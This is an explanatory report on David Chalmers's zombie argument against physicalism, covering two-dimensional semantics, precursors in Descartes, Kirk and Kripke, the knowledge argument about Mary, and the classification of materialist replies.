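# Chalmers's Zombie Argument Against Physicalism and Its Four Versions

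## Physicalism, possible worlds and the two intensions of a sentence

The zombie argument is an argument in the philosophy of mind against physicalism (often called "materialism"), the view that everything is physical or that the physical facts fix whatever else there is. Its best-known defender is the Australian philosopher David Chalmers, who presented it in a 1996 book and reworked it in a 2009 paper. Chalmers argues that we can conceive of a creature that matches a conscious person particle for particle but has no experience at all, so such a creature is in some sense possible. He concludes that the physical facts do not settle the facts about consciousness, and that physicalism is therefore false.

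Most of the difficulty comes from the phrase "in some sense possible". Distinguishing the senses requires concepts from both the metaphysics of possibility and the theory of meaning.

### Zombies, P and Q

In everyday use, "conscious" can mean awake or able to report one's own state of mind. The zombie argument concerns phenomenal consciousness, or experience. In his 1995 paper *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers calls a mental state conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it, and he applies the same test to whole organisms. For example, there is something it is like to taste chocolate, but presumably nothing it is like to be a brick.

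A zombie is exactly like a conscious being except that it has no experience. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers describes his own zombie twin. Chalmers is looking out of the window at some trees, eating a chocolate bar and feeling a dull ache in his right shoulder. His twin's body is doing all the same things. Light from the leaves reaches the twin's eyes, and he says they are green if asked. He is awake and can direct his attention and report on his inner states, because these abilities depend only on what his brain and body do, which is exactly what Chalmers's do. But he has no sensation of green, no taste of chocolate and no feeling of pain. Film zombies are nearly the opposite, since they are clumsy and unreflective but may still have experiences, such as taste when they eat their victims.

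Few people, if any, think that zombies actually exist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* (2003). Chalmers does not, and he expects that any real replica of him would be conscious. His argument requires only that there could have been zombies, or better, a zombie world, physically identical to ours but without any experience.

In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* (2009), Chalmers uses P for the conjunction of all microphysical truths about the universe, which covers every fundamental feature of every fundamental entity in the language of microphysics. Q is a truth about experience, usually "someone is conscious", in which case "P and not Q" describes a zombie world. A more specific Q makes "P and not Q" easier to satisfy. If Q is the truth that a certain person is having a certain experience of red, then "P and not Q" also holds at a physically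 identical world where that one person is a zombie, or merely sees a slightly different shade.

### Possible worlds

A possible world is a complete way things might have been. Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) illustrates the idea with two dice, A and B. They can land in thirty-six ways, one of which is the way they do land. The other thirty-five are states that the same two dice could have been in. Similarly, possible worlds are ways the whole history of the universe could have gone, not remote planets. A sentence is possible if it is true at some world, necessary if it is true at every world, and contingent if it is true at some and false at others.

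Which worlds count as possible depends on what one holds fixed. Natural possibility holds the laws of nature fixed. A cubic mile of gold is naturally possible, though nobody has assembled one, but a stable cubic mile of uranium-235 is not. Metaphysical possibility is possibility in the broadest sense, and it allows the laws to vary. There could have been a universe without gravity, or one in which a cubic mile of uranium-235 was stable. A male vixen is impossible even in this sense. Chalmers suggests thinking of the metaphysically possible worlds, figuratively, as those God could have created. In 1996 he used the term "logically possible" for such worlds, and he argued that all and only the logically possible worlds are metaphysically possible, which many of his critics dispute.

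The zombie argument concerns metaphysical possibility throughout. Suppose that laws of nature tie experiences to brain states, as a law ties the pressure of a mole of gas to its temperature and volume. Then every replica of a conscious person would be conscious, and zombies would be naturally impossible. A dualist, who thinks experience is something over and above the physical, can accept this. She thinks these laws are an extra ingredient of the world and could have been different or absent, just as the constant in the gas law could have had another value. Experiments on replicas could not settle her dispute with the physicalist, because they disagree about worlds with other laws.

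### Why physicalism rules out P without Q

Kripke's picture of God creating the world helps here. To make a kangaroo, God only has to put the particles in the right places. The kangaroo is then alive, and he doesn't have to add life separately. Kripke applied the picture to heat and pain. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving. To create the firing of C-fibres, the nerve fibres that philosophers conventionally pair with pain, he only has to create creatures with C-fibres that fire. But to make the creatures feel the firing as pain, rather than as a tickle or not at all, it seems that he must do something more. Kripke based an argument of his own about pain on this appearance. The appearance may be deceptive, and a physicalist has to say that it is, because on her view God had nothing left to do once he had fixed the physics.

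Kripke therefore held that a materialist must take the mental facts to follow necessarily from the physical facts. In a passage that Lloyd quotes in *Twilight of the Zombies*, the philosopher Michael Tye similarly says that any physicalist must believe that the microphysical facts determine all the facts.

Suppose there is a possible world with P but without Q, where every particle is as it is here and nobody is conscious. Our world contains consciousness, so the two worlds differ, and the difference cannot be physical because they match physically. Something in our world is then neither physical nor fixed by the physical. Physicalism therefore implies that no possible world has P without Q. A single zombie world would refute it, even if that world's laws were very different from ours.

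Some philosophers doubt that a claim about possible worlds fully captures physicalism. Chalmers grants the doubt but points out that nearly all of them still accept that physicalism implies such a claim, which is all his argument requires.

### The "that's all" clause

The implication, as stated, has a small flaw. Imagine a world that contains a perfect physical copy of ours and also some angels, made of ectoplasm, who live in a separate realm and feel joy. P is true in that world. Now let Q be the sentence "nothing without a physical body feels joy", and suppose that Q is true in our world. Q is false in the angel world, so there is a possible world where P is true and Q is false. This doesn't count against physicalism about our world, which has no angels in it, because a physicalist shouldn't have to prove that angels are impossible.

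The problem arises because Q is a negative truth, which an addition to the world can make false. There are two ways to fix this. Chalmers restricts Q to positive truths, which still hold at any world that contains the whole of ours as a part. "Someone is conscious" is a positive truth, since adding angels could not make it false. The alternative is to strengthen P with a "that's all" clause, T, which says that the world is a minimal one satisfying P, with nothing in it beyond what P requires. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson formulated physicalism this way, as the claim that every minimal physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate of it in every respect. The angel world is not minimal, so T excludes it, and Q can then be any truth about experience.

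### What is necessary and what can be known by thinking

The zombie argument starts from what a person can work out by reasoning alone and concludes something about what could have been the case. A truth is a priori if someone can know it independently of experience, and necessary if things could not have been otherwise. Before Kripke, many philosophers tended to treat these as one property. Kripke objected that the first concerns knowledge, while the second concerns the world, regardless of what anybody knows about it. His example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, which nobody had then proved or refuted. If the conjecture is true, it is necessarily true, because arithmetic could not have been different. It does not follow that anybody knows it a priori, or even that anybody could.

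Substances give a clearer case. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, so it is not a priori, but Kripke argued that it is necessary. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam reached the same conclusion through science fiction. *Meaning and Reference* (Putnam 1973) describes a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes, rivers and rain has a complicated chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. Under ordinary conditions nobody could tell this liquid from water, and the inhabitants, who speak English, call it "water". Visitors from Earth who tested its chemistry would report that it is not water.

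Putnam then moves the example from another planet to another possible world, in which XYZ fills the lakes of Earth itself. He again concludes that XYZ is not water, because our word "water" refers to the substance that people actually drink and bathe in here, which is H2O. In Kripke's terminology, the word is a rigid designator, which means that it refers to the same thing at every world. The people in Putnam's story therefore drink XYZ and have no water in their lakes. Putnam says that once we have discovered that water is H2O, nothing would count as a world in which water is XYZ. "Water is H2O" is thus necessary and yet a posteriori (knowable only through experience).

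Putnam himself concluded that "conceivability is no proof of possibility," and a physicalist can apply this to zombies. People can conceive that water is not H2O, even though this is impossible, and perhaps zombies are also conceivable but impossible. Chalmers's answer depends on a closer analysis of the water case, using tools that he put together from the work of Kripke, Putnam and several other philosophers of language.

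### Two intensions

In this branch of philosophy, a sentence's intension is a function from possible worlds to truth values, and a word's intension is a function from possible worlds to the things the word refers to. For example, the sentence "water is not H2O" can be evaluated at the world where the watery stuff, the clear drinkable liquid in the lakes and taps, is XYZ.

If the XYZ world turns out to be the actual one, the chemists were wrong and the liquid in the taps has always been XYZ. A reasonable speaker should then say that water is not H2O, and the sentence "Water is not H2O" is true. If the taps actually contain H2O, then "water" refers to H2O, and the XYZ world is only a way things might have gone. The sentence is false of that world, for Putnam's reason. The same sentence can therefore be true or false of the same world, depending on whether a speaker takes that world as actual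 or as counterfactual.

In *Two-Dimensional Semantics* (2006), Chalmers sets out a grid of this kind for the word "water". For the sentence "water is not H2O", the grid is as follows. Each row gives the world taken as actual, which settles what "water" refers to, and each column gives the world the sentence is about.

| "Water is not H2O" | said of the H2O world | said of the XYZ world |
|---|---|---|
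| if the H2O world is actual | false | false |
| if the XYZ world is actual | true | true |

The primary intension is the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the world that settles the reference is also the world under discussion. It gives false at the H2O world and true at the XYZ world. The secondary intension is the top row, which is the row for the actual world, and it gives false at both worlds. Let F(v, w) be the entry in row v and column w, and let a be the actual world. The primary intension takes each world w to F(w, w), and the secondary intension takes w to F(a, w). At the actual world both are F(a, a), so both give the sentence's actual truth value.

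A sentence is primarily possible ("1-possible", as Chalmers abbreviates it) if its primary intension is true at some possible world, and secondarily possible ("2-possible") if its secondary intension is. Secondary possibility is ordinary metaphysical possibility. "Water is not H2O" is primarily possible but secondarily impossible. Both kinds of possibility use the same set of possible worlds, which includes the XYZ world, but different sentences count as true at that world under each.

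To find a primary intension, one asks what one should say if the world turned out a certain way. If the lakes had held H2O and the oceans XYZ, people would probably have called both water. If the stuff in both had been 95 per cent one substance and 5 per cent another, they would probably have kept the word for the first. People can make these judgments without a definition of "water", and "watery stuff" is only a rough label for the pattern in them. The description of the world must not use the word "water", because otherwise anyone could settle the question by including "water is H2O" in the description of the XYZ world. More exactly, the primary intension of a sentence S is true at a world if "if D, then S" is a priori, where D is a complete description of that world in neutral terms.

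Strictly, a world that someone takes as actual must be a centered world, which is a possible world with one individual and one moment marked in it, like the "you are here" on a map. Without the mark, "I" and "now" would refer to nothing in particular. At a world centered on Napoleon in the middle of a battle, "I" refers to Napoleon and "now" refers to that moment. Laura Schroeter's *The 2D Argument Against Materialism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) therefore adds to P an indication of one's own location in the world.

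Chalmers holds that, in general, a sentence is necessary exactly when its secondary intension is true at every world, and a priori exactly when its primary intension is true at every world. "Water is H2O" reverses every entry in the table, so its secondary intension is true at both worlds while its primary intension is false at the XYZ world. It is therefore necessary but not a priori. "Water is watery stuff" is a priori, more or less, but contingent, since XYZ could have filled the lakes. Speaks (2007) observes in *The two-dimensionalism of The Conscious Mind* that a defender of the theory has to produce, for every necessary a posteriori sentence, a primary intension that is false at some world. This is easy enough for sentences about water, heat and the planet Venus. Whether it can always be done is disputed, and some philosophers of language reject this account of meaning altogether.

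Physicalism is a claim about secondary possibility. Physicalists hold that, given what mass, charge and pain really are, there could not have been P without Q. They can accept that "P and not Q" is primarily possible, just as a chemist can accept that "water is not H2O" is. But a priori reflection on zombies bears first on primary intensions, so an argument from conceivability to the falsity of physicalism has to get from primary to secondary possibility.

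## Earlier arguments from conceivability, from Descartes to Kirk

Philosophers drew conclusions about the mind from what they could conceive long before anyone distinguished primary from secondary possibility. The best-known early example comes from the seventeenth-century French philosopher René Descartes, who argued from the conceivability of a mind without a body. The zombie argument starts from the reverse case, a body without a mind.

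### Descartes's disembodied mind

Chalmers gives one version of the argument in four steps, where B stands for the speaker's body or for any other physical thing:

1. I can conceive that I am not B.
2. If I can conceive this, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, then I am in fact not B.
4. Therefore I am not B.

Step 1 relies on how easily people can imagine existing without a body. Since B could be any physical thing, the conclusion is that the speaker is not a physical thing.

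Step 3 holds, even though most things that are possible are not actually so, because "Descartes" and "B" are rigid designators. Descriptions work differently. Benjamin Franklin was the inventor of bifocals, but he could have existed without anyone inventing them, because "the inventor of bifocals" fits different people at different worlds, or nobody. Rigid designators do not vary in this way, so if "Descartes" and "B" refer to one thing, Descartes could not have existed without B. Kripke therefore calls it "plainly inadmissible" to grant that the mind could exist without the body while denying that the two are distinct. Anyone who rejects Descartes's conclusion has to reject the claim of possibility.

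The two intensions show how to do so. We can imagine a world containing a thinking spirit with no body, and mark that spirit as the center. If this turns out to be my actual situation, I should conclude that I am not B. The primary intension of "I am not B" is therefore true at that world, and the sentence is primarily possible. But if I am in fact B, "I" still refers to B when I talk about other ways things could have gone, and the spirit is somebody else. "I am not B" is then secondarily impossible. Conceiving of the spirit establishes only primary possibility, while step 3 is true only of secondary possibility, so the argument is invalid.

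Giving "possible" one sense throughout doesn't save the argument. If it means secondarily possible, step 2 fails, and if it means primarily possible, step 3 fails. "Water is not H2O" is a counterexample in both cases. A defender might instead use "conceive" more strictly, so that nobody counts as conceiving that water is not H2O once its chemistry is settled. But then whether I can conceive of being distinct from B depends on what I actually am, which is the point in dispute. Chalmers sees no straightforward repair and thinks any repair would need more than the two-dimensional tools.

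### Duplicates without minds

Descartes also came close to the idea of a zombie. He held that animals are automata, whose behaviour can be explained mechanically in full, and he asked whether a machine could pass for a human being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it could not, because it would be unable to use language creatively or act sensibly in arbitrarily varied situations. He thought a human body that lost its mind might still breathe and digest, and might even walk or sing mindlessly, but could not do anything distinctively human, so the question of zombies did not arise for him.

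That changed in the nineteenth century, when scientists began to think that every physical effect has a physical cause, human movements included. Some thinkers accepted this but could not see how experience could be physical. The English biologist T. H. Huxley concluded that human beings are "conscious automata". On his view, known as epiphenomenalism, experiences are by-products of the brain and have no effect on anything physical. If so, removing all experience from the world would not change how any body moves.

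The English philosopher G. F. Stout used this consequence as an objection to epiphenomenalism in his book *Mind and Matter* (1931). If epiphenomenalism is true, he argued, it ought to be credible that nature would have run the same course if nobody had ever experienced anything. Human bodies would still have gone through the motions of building bridges and writing books, "of speaking in Parliament, of arguing about materialism, and so on". Stout thought this would be incredible to common sense. The British philosopher Robert Kirk points out in *Zapping the Zombies* (2006) that Stout was describing a zombie world without using the word.

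Philosophers in the 1970s used such cases to argue against physicalism. One target was the identity theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* presents as the view that experiences are identical to brain processes, rather than merely accompanying them. Keith Campbell's book *Body and Mind* (1970) describes an "imitation man", whose brain states have exactly the same physical and chemical properties as ours but who feels no pain and sees no colours. If such a man is possible, the brain process that accompanies pain could occur without pain, so the two are not identical.

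Campbell's case rested on his view that mental concepts are hybrids. As a review also titled *Body and Mind* explains, he thought that they partly describe brain states and behaviour and partly describe how things feel, and that one description could be true without the other. The reviewer complained that Campbell supported this largely by reminding readers that groaning and brain activity are different from being hurt, which an identity theorist could call begging the question. Campbell settled on what he called a "new" epiphenomenalism, a version of the doctrine that Stout had tried to discredit. *Imitation-Man and the 'New' Epiphenomenalism* (1978) discusses this position.

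### Kirk's two papers of 1974

Most of those who used unconscious duplicates in the 1970s assumed that they were possible, but Kirk tried to prove it. Andrii Leonov (2016), in *Роберт Кірк — засновник філософських зомбі* ("Robert Kirk, founder of philosophical zombies"), traces his interest to a first-year class on Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher who explained the mind in terms of dispositions to behave. A student remarked that zombies existed. She meant the voodoo kind, but the remark turned Kirk from a convinced physicalist into what he later called a "zombie freak". In *Zombies and Consciousness* (2005), Kirk recalls that cooler-headed colleagues accused him of begging the question and asked why the apparent conceivability of zombies should prove that they are possible. He answered with two papers. Larry Hauser (2006), in a review of *Zombies and Consciousness*, credits him with being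 the first to call unconscious duplicates "zombies".

"Sentience and Behaviour" tells the story of Dan, who one day cuts his hand. He winces, cries out and nurses it, but he also says in astonishment that he feels nothing and cannot control his complaints. Six months later the same thing happens with smell. He looks pleased by a rose and praises its scent, while protesting that he smells nothing. His other senses follow at six-month intervals, and the protests take more and more effort. When only hearing is left, he manages to shout that he fears it will go too. After another six months in a psychiatric ward, the doctors pronounce him cured, but some of his friends fear that a zombie has replaced him.

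Kirk meant this to show that the friends' hypothesis is coherent, not that anyone has actually become a zombie. At each stage it makes sense to suppose that Dan has lost one more kind of experience, so it should still make sense at the last stage, when he behaves normally again and can no longer protest.

The second paper, "Zombies v. Materialists", adds an episode to *Gulliver's Travels*. Scientists even smaller than the Lilliputians get into Gulliver's head and disconnect his brain from the nerves that run to and from it. They monitor the incoming signals and send out signals that make the body behave just as Gulliver would have. Kirk calls the result Zulliver and argues that Zulliver has no experiences, since he is only a puppet with the puppeteers inside.

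Zulliver is not a zombie in Chalmers's sense, because a team of scientists takes the place of a working brain. He is a direct counterexample only to theories that define mental states by behaviour or causal role. To challenge physicalism in general, Kirk argued that physicalists are committed to what he called the Entailment Thesis, that the physical truths entail the mental truths by logical or conceptual necessity. He reasoned that if nothing about Zulliver's insides entails that he has experiences, rearranging them into a normal brain would not create an entailment either. Gulliver might well regain his feelings once the scientists reconnected him, but this would not follow from the physical description alone.

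Kirk later rejected both arguments. In his *Zombies* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that they "fall well short of their target". In 2005 he faulted them for assuming that a story without any apparent inconsistency describes a genuine possibility, an assumption his colleagues had asked him to justify. He also came to think that there is a principled way to distinguish Gulliver from Zulliver. He has since argued that zombies are not even conceivable. Dmytro Sepetyi writes in *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide* (2021) that the 1974 argument drew little attention until Chalmers revived it in 1996.

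### Kripke on pain and C-fibres

Chalmers's argument owes more to Kripke, who gave a more careful argument from conceivability in the 1970 lectures that became *Naming and Necessity*. His main target was the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres. Identity theorists usually took this to be a contingent truth, like the truth that Franklin was the inventor of bifocals. Kripke replied that "pain" and "C-fibre firing" are both rigid designators, so the identity is necessary if it is true at all. He also denied that being a pain could be an accidental feature of a brain state, as being an inventor was an accidental feature of Franklin. He asked his audience to think of a pain they had once had and consider whether that very sensation could have existed without being a sensation, an idea he found absurd.

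The identity theorist must therefore hold that C-fibres could not have fired without pain, and that pain could not have occurred without C-fibres firing. Yet each seems possible without the other. In Kripke's terms, the identity appears contingent, and the identity theorist has to explain why it appears so if it is in fact necessary.

This can be done for heat. Heat is necessarily molecular motion, yet it seems that it might have turned out to be something else. People identify heat by the sensation it causes in them, and there could have been creatures who got this sensation from something other than molecular motion. They would be in the same epistemic situation as us, in that everything would seem to them just as it seems to us. If they used "heat" for whatever caused the sensation, their sentence "heat is molecular motion" would be false, but what they called "heat" would not be heat.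 Someone who thinks that heat might not have been molecular motion is thinking of a real possibility but misdescribing it.

A parallel explanation for pain would need a creature to whom everything seems as it does to a person in pain, but who is not in pain. No such creature is possible, because for everything to seem that way is to be in pain. Heat and the sensation of heat can each exist without the other, but pain and the feeling of pain cannot. So if C-fibres could fire without anyone feeling pain, they could fire without pain, and the identity theory is false.

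Kripke said that the failure of the usual explanation did not prove that no other explanation was available, but he suspected that it counted heavily against the usual forms of materialism.

Chalmers reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. "Pain is C-fibre firing" is apparently contingent.
2. If so, there is a world where someone in my epistemic situation makes the corresponding statement and it is false.
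3. If there is such a world, then "pain is C-fibre firing" is itself false at some world.
4. If it is false at some world, it is false at ours, because both terms are rigid.
5. Therefore pain is not C-fibre firing.

Descartes's argument has nothing like step 3, which infers that one's own statement is false from the fact that a counterpart's statement is false. This inference is close to the move from primary to secondary possibility. Kripke justifies it by arguing that whatever feels like pain is pain.

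In the 1970s, the philosopher Grover Maxwell pointed out that this reasoning covers only one side of the identity. Kripke asked whether something could seem like pain without being pain, but not whether something could seem like C-fibre firing without being C-fibre firing. Perhaps science describes C-fibre firing only by what it does, and the hidden property that does these things in our world is pain itself. Then a world where some other property does them, without pain, would be compatible with the identity. Chalmers accepts this point and makes an exception for this view in his own argument. He also notes that Kripke's argument applies only to the identity theory, though one could extend it to physicalism in general by replacing the identity with "if P, then Q".

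### The "Bill" example

Chalmers thinks the biggest problem is in step 2. Suppose that a woman looking at a clear sky introduces the name "Bill" for whatever colour quality she is experiencing at the centre of her visual field. The name is a rigid designator and the quality is phenomenal blueness, so Bill is necessarily phenomenal blueness. But she cannot know this a priori, because she can work out by reasoning alone only that Bill is the quality at the centre of her visual field, not which quality that is. "Bill is phenomenal blueness" is therefore apparently contingent, like "heat is molecular motion".

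If step 2 held in general, someone in her epistemic situation could make the corresponding statement falsely. But nobody could, because anyone to whom things seem just as they seem to her has blueness at the centre of the visual field, and speaks truly in saying so. This identity is therefore true and necessary but seems contingent, and Kripke's explanation of why it seems contingent does not work. The explanation fails here, as it does for pain, because nobody can share the epistemic situation without sharing the experience. An identity theorist can reasonably reply that pain and C-fibre firing are like Bill and phenomenal blueness.

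Kripke considers a counterpart in the same epistemic situation as the thinker and checks whether the counterpart's statement is true, so he has no way to assess a sentence at worlds where the thinker's own experience is different. Primary intensions require no counterpart, because they depend on what the original speaker should conclude if a given world turns out to be actual. If the woman accepts that a world centered on someone experiencing redness is her own situation, she should conclude that Bill is phenomenal redness. "Bill is not phenomenal blueness" is therefore primarily possible, and the case is not a counterexample to the principle that whatever is conceivable is primarily possible.

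"Bill" and "pain" also differ in how their two intensions are related. The primary intension of "Bill" picks out redness at some centered worlds and blueness at others, but its secondary intension picks out blueness everywhere, so "Bill is not phenomenal blueness" can be primarily possible and secondarily impossible. If Kripke is right that whatever feels like pain is pain, the two intensions of "pain" do not differ in this way. To keep her theory, the identity theorist then has to follow Maxwell and look for a difference between the two intensions of "C-fibre firing", or deny that conceivability implies even primary possibility.

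## The argument of The Conscious Mind, 1996

Descartes and Kripke both argued against identities, which a physicalist can give up. She may allow that in some other world creatures without C-fibres, or without bodies, feel pain, as long as nothing in our world goes beyond the physical. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers therefore asks whether the physical facts leave anything about consciousness open. His basic argument has four steps:

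1. Our world contains conscious experiences.
2. Some logically possible world matches ours physically but lacks positive facts about consciousness that hold here.
3. So the facts about consciousness are further facts, beyond the physical ones.
4. So materialism is false.

Chalmers concludes that property dualism is true, but he does not posit Descartes's separate mental substance. He draws a comparison with nineteenth-century physics, in which attempts to derive electromagnetism from mechanics failed and Maxwell added new fundamental laws. Chalmers holds that further laws likewise connect physical processes with experience. He also accepts that every physical event has a physical cause, so experience seems to play no part in causing bodies to move. Stout had objected to epiphenomenalism on this ground.

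### Logical supervenience

In the book's terms, step 2 means that consciousness does not supervene logically on the physical. High-level properties supervene on low-level ones if any two possible situations with the same low-level properties also have the same high-level ones. Shape supervenes on an object's physical properties, but monetary value does not. An exact replica of the *Mona Lisa* is worth less than the original because Leonardo did not paint it. Since such differences come from an object's history or surroundings, Chalmers usually compares whole worlds.

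Supervenience is natural if it holds across all naturally possible worlds, and logical if it holds across all logically possible worlds, roughly those that a person can describe without contradiction. Chalmers thinks that consciousness probably supervenes only naturally on the physical, but that life supervenes logically. A being that knew the position of every particle and had the concept of life could work out which things are alive.

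In 1996, Chalmers defines physicalism as the claim that all positive facts about our world supervene logically on the physical facts. Deriving facts about life from physical facts would not require a definition of life. Similarly, nobody has a perfect definition of "round" in simpler mathematical terms, but the equation 2x² + 3y² = 1 is enough to establish that its curve is round, if the word applies to anything like it. This answers the common worry that everyday facts can't be derived from physics because hardly any everyday concept has an exact definition.

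### The case for a zombie world

Chalmers uses the example of a mile-high unicycle to explain how to show that something is logically possible. None has ever existed, but the description makes sense, and anyone who calls it contradictory should say where the contradiction lies. He thinks the same is true of zombies, and admits that this judgment rests on intuition.

A contradiction can go unnoticed. Someone who imagines leading mathematicians announcing a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem might think he has conceived of the theorem being false, but he has only imagined a world where the theorem is true and the mathematicians have made a mistake. A critic has to find a similar mistake in the claim that zombies are conceivable. She might argue, for example, that anyone who imagines all the physics has already imagined the experience too.

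To weaken the habit of associating brains with experience, Chalmers borrows an example from the American philosopher Ned Block. The people of China each simulate one neuron, with radio links for synapses, and together they control a robot body. Chalmers suspects that this system would be conscious, but he holds that someone could deny it without contradiction. He sees no reason why replacing the people with neurons would make that denial contradictory. The example is unlikely to persuade a functionalist, who defines mental states by their causal roles. She can reply that the system does everything that having experiences consists in, just as it does everything that learning consists in.

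So the argument needs a reason to think that experience is not a matter of causal roles. Chalmers starts from how physical explanation works elsewhere. Suppose a biologist has shown how cells produce a new organism, and someone objects that she still hasn't explained reproduction. She can answer that producing a new organism is all that "reproduction" means. Physics describes structures and how they change, and these descriptions imply only further facts about structure and function. That is enough to explain reproduction, digestion and waterfalls. It would be enough to explain experience only if "experience" meant some structure or function. He thinks that defining consciousness as, say, the ability to report one's inner states changes the subject.

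He adds an argument from vagueness. Whether a computer virus is alive depends partly on where we draw the boundaries of "alive", and he thinks every functional concept is vague in this way. But whether there is something it is like to be a mouse does not seem to be up to us. Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, later condensed the main point into this argument: physical accounts explain at most structure and function, explaining structure and function is not enough to explain consciousness, and so no physical account can explain consciousness.

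A common reply is that vitalists once said the same about life. Chalmers answers that vitalists mostly doubted whether mere chemistry could make an organism grow, adapt and reproduce. Their doubts faded when biochemists showed how it does. They had posited a vital spirit to explain these functions, so biologists could drop it once they had a better explanation. Nobody posits experience to explain something else, because experience is one of the things we want explained. This is a good account of why the two cases differ, but it assumes that there is something to explain beyond the functions. Chalmers says openly that this assumption is the main intuition behind his arguments.

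### Inverts and partial zombies

A physically identical world where one person sees a slightly different shade would satisfy step 2, so the step does not require a zombie world. Chalmers describes two milder cases: an invert, who has different experiences from the original person, and a partial zombie, who lacks only some of the original person's experiences.

In the 1996 version, the invert has a blue experience wherever Chalmers has a red one, and vice versa. He calls blood "red" like everybody else, and no test of his behaviour or his brain would reveal the difference. Some philosophers object that human colour experience is too asymmetrical for such a swap. People can distinguish more shades of red than of yellow, and they react differently to warm and cool colours, so the invert's reactions would not match his experiences. Chalmers replies that a mismatch would be odd but not contradictory,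 and that the invert could instead experience a colour outside our usual range where Chalmers experiences red. His best reply replaces the human with a creature that sees only two colours and whose colour vision consists solely of the difference between them. Two such creatures could be physically identical but have their colour experiences swapped.

Inverts support a weaker conclusion than zombies do. The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker held, roughly, that whether someone has experience at all depends on functional organization, while which experience they have depends on neurophysiology. Someone with such a view might find inverts conceivable but not zombies. The physical facts would then explain why there is experience but not why red looks the way it does, which Chalmers considers enough to refute physicalism.

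### Water again

Many physicalists object that zombies, like water without H2O, may be conceivable but impossible. *The Conscious Mind* responds by basing the argument on primary intensions. A world with XYZ in place of H2O is possible, but calling the XYZ "water" misdescribes it. Kripke's discovery therefore does not rule out any world.

Chalmers applies this to consciousness through an analogy with water. If there were a world physically identical to ours but with no watery stuff, nothing clear and drinkable in the lakes, it would refute physicalism about water, whatever we or its inhabitants called "water". A physicalist might say that "consciousness" works like "water" and refers in every world to whatever brain process underlies the feel of experience in ours. A zombie would then count as "conscious", but it would still lack the feel of experience that we have, so its world would lack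 something that ours has. Chalmers in fact thinks that "consciousness" has matching primary and secondary intensions, since anything that feels like an experience is one, but he claims that the argument works either way.

A primary intension requires a centered world, and a zombie at the center might lack the concept of consciousness. Chalmers avoids this small technical difficulty by putting a conscious person at the center and making some of the other people zombies.

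A more serious difficulty concerns the physical terms. Reflection on zombies shows at most that the primary intension of P is true at some world without consciousness. To conclude that this world is physically identical to ours, one must also assume that the secondary intension of P is true there. Chalmers assumed this in 1996, arguing that an electron is whatever plays the electron's role in physics, at our world or any other. He found it incoherent to suppose that an electron could behave exactly like an actual proton.

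But if Grover Maxwell's objection to Kripke also applies here, "electron" refers at every world to the hidden thing that plays the electron role in ours, and the zombie world might share only the structure of our physics. In online replies to critics, which he kept up until about 2005, Chalmers says he now denies that the intensions of physical terms match. He does not think this rescues ordinary physicalism, because the hidden nature of matter would have to guarantee consciousness. That view is Russellian monism, and his 2009 restatement of the argument explicitly makes an exception for it.

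### Mary

Frank Jackson had published a different argument against physicalism, the knowledge argument, in 1982. In it, Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, but she has never seen red. When she finally sees it, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If she already knew all the physical facts and still learned a new one, then some facts are not physical.

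The knowledge argument and the zombie argument share the premise that "if P, then Q" is not a priori. If it were, Mary could deduce in her room what red is like, and reasoning alone would rule out "P and not Q". As Chalmers puts it, both arguments start from an epistemic gap, a gap in what we can know or conceive, and move to a gap in the world. In the knowledge argument, the inference is to the existence of further facts, and in the zombie argument, it is to the possibility of P without Q.

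Many critics say that Mary only learns an old fact in a new guise, like someone who knows that Superman can fly and then learns that Clark Kent can. Chalmers replies that such a person was also ignorant of a separate fact, that the reporter at the *Daily Planet* is the man in the cape. He argues that learning an old fact in a new guise always involves learning a further fact, and that Mary's further fact cannot be physical, since she already knew all the physical facts. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held instead that Mary gains only an ability, such as imagining or recognising red. The book answers them with the philosopher Brian Loar's observation that we can reason with what Mary learns, as in "if red is like this and blue is like that, purple is probably like so". That makes it look like knowledge of a fact rather than a skill.

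Physicalists tend to resist the Mary argument and the zombie argument at different places. According to Chalmers, most find it hard to deny that Mary learns something about the world, but they deny that physicalism is therefore false. Most also deny that zombies are conceivable, but find it hard to resist what follows if they are. He suggests using Mary to establish the shared premise and the zombie argument to get from there to the falsity of physicalism. This might persuade someone who holds the position in *Describing zombies*, a short comment from 2010, which questions whether zombies are logically possible but accepts that Mary learns something.

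Mary's case supports a slightly different premise from the zombie case, though. She has been conscious all along and can know that other people are too. Her case suggests that the physical facts leave open what seeing red is like, which supports the possibility of inverts more directly than that of zombies. This makes no difference to the argument against physicalism.

### Types A, B and C

One section of the book, reissued by a Brazilian philosophy course as *Uma Geografia das Posições em Filosofia da Mente*, sorts the possible positions by which premise they reject. There, Chalmers (1996) used "type C" for views that, like his own, reject physicalism. By 2003 he had given the label to a third physicalist reply, and this report uses the later scheme below.

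A type-A materialist denies the epistemic gap. She says that zombies are not conceivable on reflection, that Mary gains at most an ability, and that once scientists have explained what the brain does, nothing is left to explain. Chalmers puts Gilbert Ryle, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett in this group. Some type-A materialists say that consciousness does not exist and others that it exists and is a function of the brain, but he considers this a verbal difference, since they agree about what people can do and that there is nothing more to consciousness than that. In 1996 Chalmers called the disagreement with type-A materialists "a bridge that argument cannot cross" and estimated that almost a third of people would accept such a view and hold to it.

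A type-B materialist accepts the gap but denies that it shows anything about what consciousness is. On this view, zombies are conceivable but impossible. If the reply about water is right, she cannot say that people who conceive of zombies have misdescribed a possible world. She has to say that the world they conceive of is impossible under any description. Chalmers considers this an arbitrary restriction with no parallel elsewhere. He adds that her theory would look much like his in practice, since both link brain processes to experiences through principles that nobody can derive from physics. The difference is that she calls these principles necessary truths, while he calls them laws of nature.

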